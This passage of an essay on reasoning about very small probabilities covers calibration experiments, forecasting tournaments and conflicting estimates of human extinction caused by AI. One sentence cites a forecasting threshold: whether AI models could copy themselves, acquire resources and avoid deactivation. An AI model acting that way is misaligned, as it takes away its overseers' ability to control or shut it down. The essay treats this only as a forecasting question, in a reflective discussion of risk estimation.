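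*Advancing Certainty* argues that the probability of our model being wrong needs as much justification as any other probability, and that pointing to past scientific errors isn't enough. We know what Kelvin's mistake was and can correct it, so his failure is weaker evidence about present-day calculations. This argument is reasonable for mistakes we have identified. But Kelvin couldn't have corrected his mistake by being more careful, because radioactivity was unknown, and we may be missing something equally important. A record of past failures is still some of the best evidence we have about unknown mistakes.

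We should be precise about what X is, as a discussion under the same post shows. According to physics, there is an extremely small chance that a marble statue will wave its arm because its atoms happen to move in the same direction. One commenter said that if we saw a statue wave, we should suspect an elaborate prank, perhaps involving a duplicate statue with a sawn-off arm. So we can assign a probability of around one in a million to "we will see this statue appear to wave" and still accept the physicists' figure for the atoms.

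Estimating P(X | not A) is the hardest part of using the formula. Ord and colleagues admit that for collider disasters "we really have very little idea" what it is. They think it would be bold to set it below 0.15% without a substantial argument, but setting it that high also requires an argument. If we can't choose between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁹, our final probability is uncertain by a factor of a million, and we should report that range rather than a single figure.

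Ord and colleagues also consider whether their reasoning would forbid everything, since no argument can prove beyond doubt that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the method to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that we should have accepted the original report's figure of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that their corrected figure of one in a million is right. The weighted average is about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

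### How often people are wrong when they feel certain

Many very low probabilities come from a person's judgement rather than a calculation. In 1977 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied how often people are wrong when they say they are virtually certain. In their first experiment, described in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, people answered general-knowledge questions and gave the probability that each answer was right. When they said 100%, they were right about 70–85% of the time.

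Some people may have been unused to probabilities, so the second experiment asked for odds. People saw pairs of causes of death, chose the one that killed more Americans, and gave the odds that they were right. Their odds matched their accuracy fairly well up to about 3 to 1, but beyond that accuracy rose much more slowly than confidence. At odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time instead of 99%. At odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right only 85–90% of the time.

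The psychologists then checked whether people understood the odds and meant what they said. They gave one group a 20-minute lecture and a chart that converted odds into probabilities, but these people still gave odds of 1,000 to 1 when about 5 to 1 would have been accurate. In another version, 39 of 42 people were willing to bet money on the answers to which they had given odds of at least 50 to 1. In the last version, the researchers carried out the bets, and 13 of 19 people took part. These 13 were wrong on 12% of the answers they bet on, so the right odds would have been about 7 to 1.

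For people who claim odds of a million to one, an error rate of 5% would be at the low end of these results, yet it is 50,000 times the rate they claim. If we know only that somebody gave such odds on a question of this kind, we should treat that as modest evidence that they are right.

The experiments don't support applying the same correction everywhere. Psychologists have found that people are most overconfident about the hardest questions and tend to be underconfident about very easy ones. Judging which of two causes of death is more common is harder than it looks. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* also cites studies in which weather forecasters, expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers, who all regularly find out whether they were right, showed little or no overconfidence.

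### Forecasters and security officials

A much larger test came from a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts made by 2,860 people over three years. On average, forecasters gave the outcome they thought most likely a 65.4% chance, and it happened 63.3% of the time. This calibration is impressive because the agency had tried to exclude questions whose answers seemed more than 90% certain.

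The forecasters did worst when they were most confident. Outcomes they rated 95% likely happened about 90% of the time, while outcomes they rated 100% likely happened only 84% of the time. Giving one outcome 100% means giving the others zero, so in about one in six of these forecasts, something happened that the forecaster had implicitly called impossible. These forecasts were especially unreliable when people made them soon after a question opened.

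An hour of training cut the average overconfidence of people working alone from 4.3 to 2.0 percentage points, and trained people working in teams averaged 0.7. Experience helped less, as people in their third year were about as well calibrated as those in their first. These results are encouraging for forecasts in the middle of the scale, but even after training, accuracy still dropped for forecasts near 100%.

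*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports much worse results from 1,894 military and civilian security officials, most of them from NATO countries and their partners. The officials estimated the chances that various statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Making every judgement less extreme would have improved the scores of 96% of the officials.

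Two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence. The officials answered survey questions quickly, so the results describe their intuitions rather than finished intelligence reports. David Mandel and Alan Barnes studied 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that the analysts were underconfident, so it would be a mistake to correct every expert in the same direction.

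None of these studies can test whether someone is reliable at one in a million. By the rule of three, that would take about three million such judgements without a single error. But even rarely misjudging which claims belong at that level matters a great deal. Suppose an analyst sees equal numbers of claims that deserve one in a million and one in a billion, and mistakes one type for the other 1% of the time. About 1% of the claims labelled "one in a billion" then deserve one in a million, so claims with that label come true about 11 times as often as they should.

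### Whether you could make a million such statements

In *Infinite Certainty*, Yudkowsky uses calibration to challenge extreme confidence. Someone who is 99.99% sure of a claim should be able to make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once. At 99.9999%, they would have to make a million statements, which would take about a year at one every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could reach even 99.99% for "53 is a prime number". Each of the 10,000 statements must need a new line of reasoning, so a long list of primes would not be enough.

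*Infinite Certainty* (de Blanc, 2008), a post that borrows Yudkowsky's title, reproduces an online chat that seems to support this. De Blanc asked a friend to promise him $100 if 7 ever turned out not to be prime. The friend agreed, then made the same promise for eleven more primes up to 47. He correctly refused 27, 33, 39 and 49, but then accepted 51, which is 3 × 17, and lost the bet.

Chris Hallquist replied in *Yes, Virginia, You Can Be 99.99% (Or More!) Certain* that we can be that sure 53 is prime. A number that isn't prime must have a prime factor no greater than its square root. The square root of 53 is less than 8, so we need to check only 2, 3, 5 and 7, and none of them divides 53. De Blanc's friend lost because he became careless as the game went on, and he had been awake for a full day. His mistake about 51 gives us little reason to doubt a careful check of 53.

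Hallquist also quotes an objection that Stuart Armstrong made in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. If a well-calibrated person is 99.99% sure of each of 10,000 independent claims, about one of them should be false, but someone can be 99.99% sure of one claim without being able to think of 9,999 others that are equally secure. Hallquist had tried to write such a list himself, and soon typed "1 + 0 = 10" when he meant "1 + 9 = 10".

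Armstrong is right that the ability to produce a list is the wrong test. But Yudkowsky's argument also raises the question of how often we are wrong when we feel this sure, which is harder to dismiss. *Advancing Certainty* suggests that the image of a million statements persuades us mainly because making them would be exhausting. It proposes a different thought experiment, in which we program everything we believe into a computer that then produces all the estimates in seconds. One commenter replied that fatigue isn't the main problem. Even if a million fresh copies of him each answered a different question, he would expect tens of thousands of them to be overconfident.

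The test is easier to pass when we have a good model. Alexander calculates that a million predictions about technology, at 25 to a page, would fill about 27 books the length of *War and Peace*, and doubts that anyone could write them with only one mistake. But anybody could fill the same books by naming a million lottery ticket holders and predicting that each will lose. We can also use a long record instead of a list of predictions. If mathematicians have studied 5,000 famous theorems for an average of 200 years each without finding one to be false, that is a million theorem-years without a failure. The rule of three then puts the chance of a given theorem being found false next year below about 3 in a million.

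The test also leaves out what happens when a judgement is mistaken. Yudkowsky admitted that he would be more alarmed by a device with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world than by the Large Hadron Collider, although he didn't think he could make a million statements as secure as "the collider will not destroy the world". He called this an inconsistency and left it unresolved. The formula gives one way to resolve it. His million statements would include errors about many different subjects, but an error about the collider would lead to disaster only if the world also worked in one particular way.

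For 53, we can put numbers on both parts. Of the 40 numbers below 100 that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, 16 have smaller factors, so before checking further we would give 53 a 40% chance of not being prime. We then have to divide it by 3 and by 7. If we make one slip per 1,000 simple calculations, there is about a 0.2% chance of a mistake, which leaves at most about a 0.08% chance that 53 isn't prime. We therefore can't be 99.99% sure after a single check. If we checked again from scratch and our slips were independent, the chance that 53 isn't prime would fall to about 1 in 600,000.

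Being sure that a larger number is prime takes more work, because fewer people have checked it. A commenter on *The dangers of zero and one* thought we could become at least 99.99% sure that 1159 is prime by writing a program to try every possible divisor, looking the number up in a table, and applying a separate mathematical test by hand. The commenter put the chance of failure well below 1 in 1,000 for the program and 1 in 100 for the table, and considered the methods almost independent unless something was wrong with the checker's own brain. The commenter admitted to not having checked whether 1159 is prime, and it isn't, since it equals 19 × 61.

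## A disputed case: human extinction caused by AI

People disagree widely about the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Some put it above 10% within ten years, while others put it at one in a million or less this century. Nobody can check these estimates the way we can check with a calculator, in a few minutes, whether 1159 is prime. The two sides have no list of equally likely outcomes, no theory that yields a figure, and no record of similar cases that they both accept, so they argue largely about what should count as evidence.

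The most public dispute about very low probabilities is now over whether AI will cause human extinction. Attention to the issue surged in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic over this risk (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). The most careful comparison of people's estimates dates from 2022.

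### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The others were superforecasters, people who had already proved unusually accurate at predicting events up to about two years ahead. Participants gave probabilities and explained them, then spent four months trying to persuade one another, with bonuses for the most persuasive.

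The median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. The two groups' estimates overlapped. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reports that a quarter of the AI specialists said 12% or more and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

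We can't infer from these medians what AI researchers in general believed. Readers of the organisers' post *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement worry about extinction.

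### Why months of discussion changed few minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views. They would find this puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if the participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, since it will be decades before anyone is embarrassed by a wrong forecast for 2100. The strongest believers in AI risk did make extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

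However, Bayes' rule would not necessarily have brought the two sides together. Probabilities of 3% and 0.38% are about three bits apart in log odds, and evidence whose strength both sides agree on never closes such a gap, because it shifts both by the same number of bits. Some participants also blamed the format. One often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects.

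The organisers then ran a more intensive study with 22 people, which Ezra Karger described in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). One group put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25% and the other at 0.1%. They spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but hardly converged. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. Learning whether the most informative one had happened could be expected to close only about one of the 25 percentage points between the groups.

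The groups' forecasts were closer on other questions. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, of at least one of a broader set of disasters in the next thousand years, which included extinction and the loss of at least half the population. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. Karger also suspects a deeper disagreement about how fragile the world is, because participants in the original tournament who gave higher figures for AI tended to do the same for nuclear war and engineered diseases.

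The sceptics gave about a 1% chance that, by 2030, an independent evaluator would find that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. If that happened, they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. Multiplying the two 1% figures gives one in 10,000, so anyone who shares both answers cannot consistently put the risk lower than that, for example at one in a million. Lindley recommended this kind of check.

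### Percentages and odds

The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, first asking for percentages. In a follow-up, they showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities, then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median answers for extinction by 2100 were:

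| Group and format | Any cause | Caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, percentages | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, percentages | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public, percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, "1 in X" | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's median probability of extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, or about 19 bits, although the new question contained no information about AI. Many people may have meant only that extinction was possible but very unlikely. They could express that as 2% on a percentage scale, but after seeing examples in the millions, they may have needed a much smaller number.

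The organisers changed the format and the examples at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the change in answers came from each. One reader suggested separating the two effects by asking for percentages with examples of very rare events, and for odds with examples of common ones such as rolling a five. A member of the organisers' staff expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because the specialists already had views and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. Another reader replied that even an effect a thousand times smaller would matter a great deal. In 2024 Karger still thought nobody knew how to get reliable forecasts of very improbable events from people.

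The survey is good evidence that someone's answer of "2%" or "1 in 30 million" may depend more on how the question was asked than on anything they know, but it gives us no reason to prefer the lower figure.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reports on the first 38 of its 172 questions to have an outcome. Four were about how well AI would do on tests, and both groups underestimated it. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

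| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the specialists' forecasts by a factor of about 65, or six bits. But a general improvement in language models would raise all four results, so the evidence is weaker than that. The superforecasters clearly expected slower progress than occurred. Still, a well-calibrated person who makes 43 forecasts of 2.3% should expect about one of those events to happen.

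On other subjects, both groups made the opposite mistake, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and faster growth in carbon capture than actually occurred. Across all 38 questions, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change. Forecasters' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of extinction risk.

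So the results support higher estimates of how fast AI will improve, but are only weak evidence about whether it will then kill everyone. The sceptics in Karger's later study already expected very powerful AI by 2100 and still put the risk at 0.1%. The next group of questions will have answers in 2030.

### The case for a very low figure

*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, a post by Brian Chau on the blog From the New World, argues that probabilities in large systems are often very close to 0 or 1. The chance that 20 tossed coins all land heads is below one in a million, and for 40 coins it is below one in a trillion. Chau therefore rejects the idea that any unprecedented disaster deserves at least a 1% chance because smaller disasters have happened.

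More complicated systems can behave similarly. As links are added at random between the points of a huge network, the probability that some route visits every point exactly once stays near 0 until there are enough links, then rises to near 1 after only slightly more are added. Chau uses this example to reject the intuition that a complicated system always has at least a few per cent chance of doing something unexpected, but doesn't treat it as a proof about AI.

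Chau's evidence about AI itself comes from history. Earlier scientific and industrial revolutions began with rapid innovation, then slowed and eventually stagnated. Many had more impact than AI had when Chau was writing, but all stagnated long before producing anything like a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Chau adds that exponential growth needs exponentially growing resources in the long run.

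This argument relies on both structure and a historical record, and each part has a gap. A large system may be almost certain to produce one outcome without our knowing which, just as nobody knew which way Yudkowsky's coin was biased. If AI is either almost certain to kill everyone or almost certain not to, someone who gives the first possibility a 1% chance should put the risk of extinction at about 1%.

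We would have to judge from past inventions whether a general law protects humanity, but there are too few of them to support a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. If a hundred major inventions have failed to kill humanity, Laplace's rule gives the next one about a 1% chance of doing so. Haldane's method, which starts with even odds that such a law exists, lowers this to about one in 10,000. Also, if an invention had killed everyone, no one would be alive to record it. To justify one in a million, Chau's readers need a reason beyond this record to be much more confident in the law.

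Chau also discusses a reply from Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, who argues that a person thinking about a system can still be wrong however large it is, and that this chance doesn't shrink as the system grows. Chau answers that we should trust well-supported patterns until someone produces contrary evidence or a definite flaw, and that Nanda's reasoning suits metaphysical questions such as whether God exists. Chau is right that the possibility of error doesn't by itself justify a probability of 1%. But the dispute is about how strong the pattern is, and past technologies may be a poor guide to one that could do its own research.

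### Alexander's reply to "one in a million"

In 2015 an online calculator for AI risk offered 0.01% as its lowest probability of dangerous superintelligence within a century. Several people complained that this was far too high. One put the probability of even human-level AI this century at "maybe 1 in a million or less". Scott Alexander answered them on Slate Star Codex, partly with the test of whether someone could make a million equally secure statements and be wrong only about once.

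Alexander also showed what such a figure implies about other questions. If there is a 10% chance that human-level intelligence is mostly a matter of scaling up a rat's brain, and a 10% chance that researchers can at least build a rat-level AI this century, then the chance of human-level AI is at least about 1%. Someone who says one in a million must therefore think at least one of these steps is extremely unlikely, and Alexander doubted that the people complaining had even thought about them.

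In a survey of 1,400 readers of the website LessWrong, about 80 were at least 99.9% sure that our galaxy contains other intelligent life, and about 170 were at least 99.9% sure that it doesn't. At least about 80 of these 250 people were therefore wrong, though at that level of confidence they should have expected no more than one error in a thousand.

Alexander's argument relies on the record of human overconfidence and on his own rough probabilities for different routes to AI. It works best against the claim that human-level AI is nearly impossible, which looks much less plausible now than it did in 2015. It is weaker against someone who expects powerful AI but thinks extinction would need several further things to go wrong. Given the sceptics' 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction implies a probability of about 1 in 900,000 once such AI exists, and that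 person would still have to explain this figure.

### Cowen's appeal to radical uncertainty

Tyler Cowen distrusts attempts to calculate such risks. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he argues that nobody foresaw the effects of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels, and that nobody can foresee those of AI. He calls extinction "a distant possibility", but says the same of every other specific future. He also warns that people who keep arguing about the subject tend to become more pessimistic, because a story in which everything is destroyed is much easier to tell than one in which a complicated society adapts.

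Alexander calls Cowen's reasoning the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", which is to conclude that all will be well because we have no idea what will happen. One way to repair the argument would be to start from a low base rate, by counting a hundred past inventions, none of which killed humanity. Alexander replies that we could equally count about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent human-like species replaced its predecessor, and conclude that the rate is close to 100%. Laplace's rule would give about 1% for the inventions and 93% for the species, but we can't learn which group AI belongs to by counting cases.

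Alexander's own figure in 2023 was 33%. He had thought about the question a great deal, but the post includes no calculation, so the number is a personal judgement. He complained that Cowen gave no number and that "distant possibility" could mean anything from 1% to 33%.

The reply shows that uncertainty alone can't justify a low figure, but it doesn't answer Cowen's point about stories, which is that personal judgements err in a particular direction. If vivid disasters are easier to imagine than gradual adjustment, thinking about the question at length could raise an estimate without adding any information. Cowen would need to show how large this effect is before we could correct for it.

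### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using any figure

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI, whether high or low, are too unreliable to guide policy. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to explain why, and a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic.

One way to estimate the probability is to use past cases, but they think that animal extinctions, industrial revolutions and deadly accidents are all too different from the loss of control over a superintelligence. Another way is to use a theory. For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones, and use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. The risk from AI depends on technological progress and government decisions, and nobody has a comparable model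 of those. That leaves personal judgement, and even after months of discussion, the tournament's forecasts differed by a factor of 100 or more.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record doesn't show that their estimates of small risks are reliable, because ordinary scores hardly detect exaggeration of those risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they predict, with the probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. One always reports the true probability, while the other does the same except that they report 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Under a common scoring rule, we would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the exact forecaster would score better.

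That calculation assumes that the forecasters predict different events. If they predict the same ones, their scores differ only on events with a probability below 1%, so most of the noise cancels out. A rough calculation then suggests that telling them apart takes about 100,000 forecasts, or about a thousand if every event has a probability below 1%. So with a long enough list of rare events, we could detect a forecaster who never goes below 1%. By the same method, detecting one who never goes below one in a million would take around ten million forecasts of events rarer than that.

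Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high. People who find AI alarming are more likely to study its risks, and under some scoring rules the penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens is unlimited, which encourages higher guesses. They also think there are reasons forecasters might guess too low, but find those reasons less persuasive. They leave them aside because they place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions.

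One reader objected that uncertainty undermines low estimates of the risk as well as high ones. The essay also claims that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which needs evidence as much as an estimate of 10% does. Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice is easier to defend. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

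*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They think the pace of social change will depend more on how quickly people and organisations adapt than on AI's abilities, and they want a broad range of defences, especially measures that make society more resilient. The four theses that set out this position give no probability of extinction, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier argument.

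### Estimates of 10% or more

Coxon's resignation prompted a former colleague, Evan Hubinger, to give a much higher estimate. Hubinger leads research at Anthropic on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Hubinger on the chance that AI kills everyone: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

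*Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considers the current risk low, so the 10% estimate is about systems that don't exist yet. It is a personal judgement about a chain of events: developers build a superintelligence, they fail to control it, and it kills everyone. If these three steps were equally probable, each given the ones before, a total of 10% would require about 46% for each step, and a total of one in a million would require 1%. Neither set of numbers is obviously absurd, which helps explain how informed people's estimates can differ so much.

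The best reason to give Hubinger's estimate weight is that he works closely with the technology. VandeHei and Allen, who had spent months talking to dozens of people at Anthropic and OpenAI, note that insiders see models before the public does. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Critics reply that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour them. Commercial motives are a poor explanation for the warning from Coxon, who resigned. But if people who fear AI are more likely to take these jobs, we would hear many such warnings even if the risk were small.

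In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the writer Tim Harford mocks the practice of making up a figure and calling it "P(doom)", short for the probability of doom. Hubinger's personal estimate of 10% does show how worried he is, and it is specific enough for others to dispute, but it is no more precise than the judgement behind it.

People also use the same number to answer different questions. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, while the tournament's forecasts ran to 2100. A constant 10% risk per decade from 2026 to 2100 would compound to about 54%, although Hubinger's statement doesn't cover later decades. Maxwell describes the 10% as the risk without proper safeguards, but the words VandeHei and Allen quote don't include that condition. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay had raised this problem in general. The probability of disaster may be low only because we expect people to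 respond to the danger, so a low probability can't show that the response is unnecessary.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has joined the advisory panel of a new institute for AI safety without settling on a figure for the probability of extinction. In Gowers (2026), *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, he says he doesn't know how worried he ought to be. He argues that if mathematicians could cut the probability by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. This calculation doesn't require an exact estimate of the risk, but it assumes that the risk is at least 0.1%. If the risk were one in a million, eliminating it would save about 8,000 of the people alive today in expectation.
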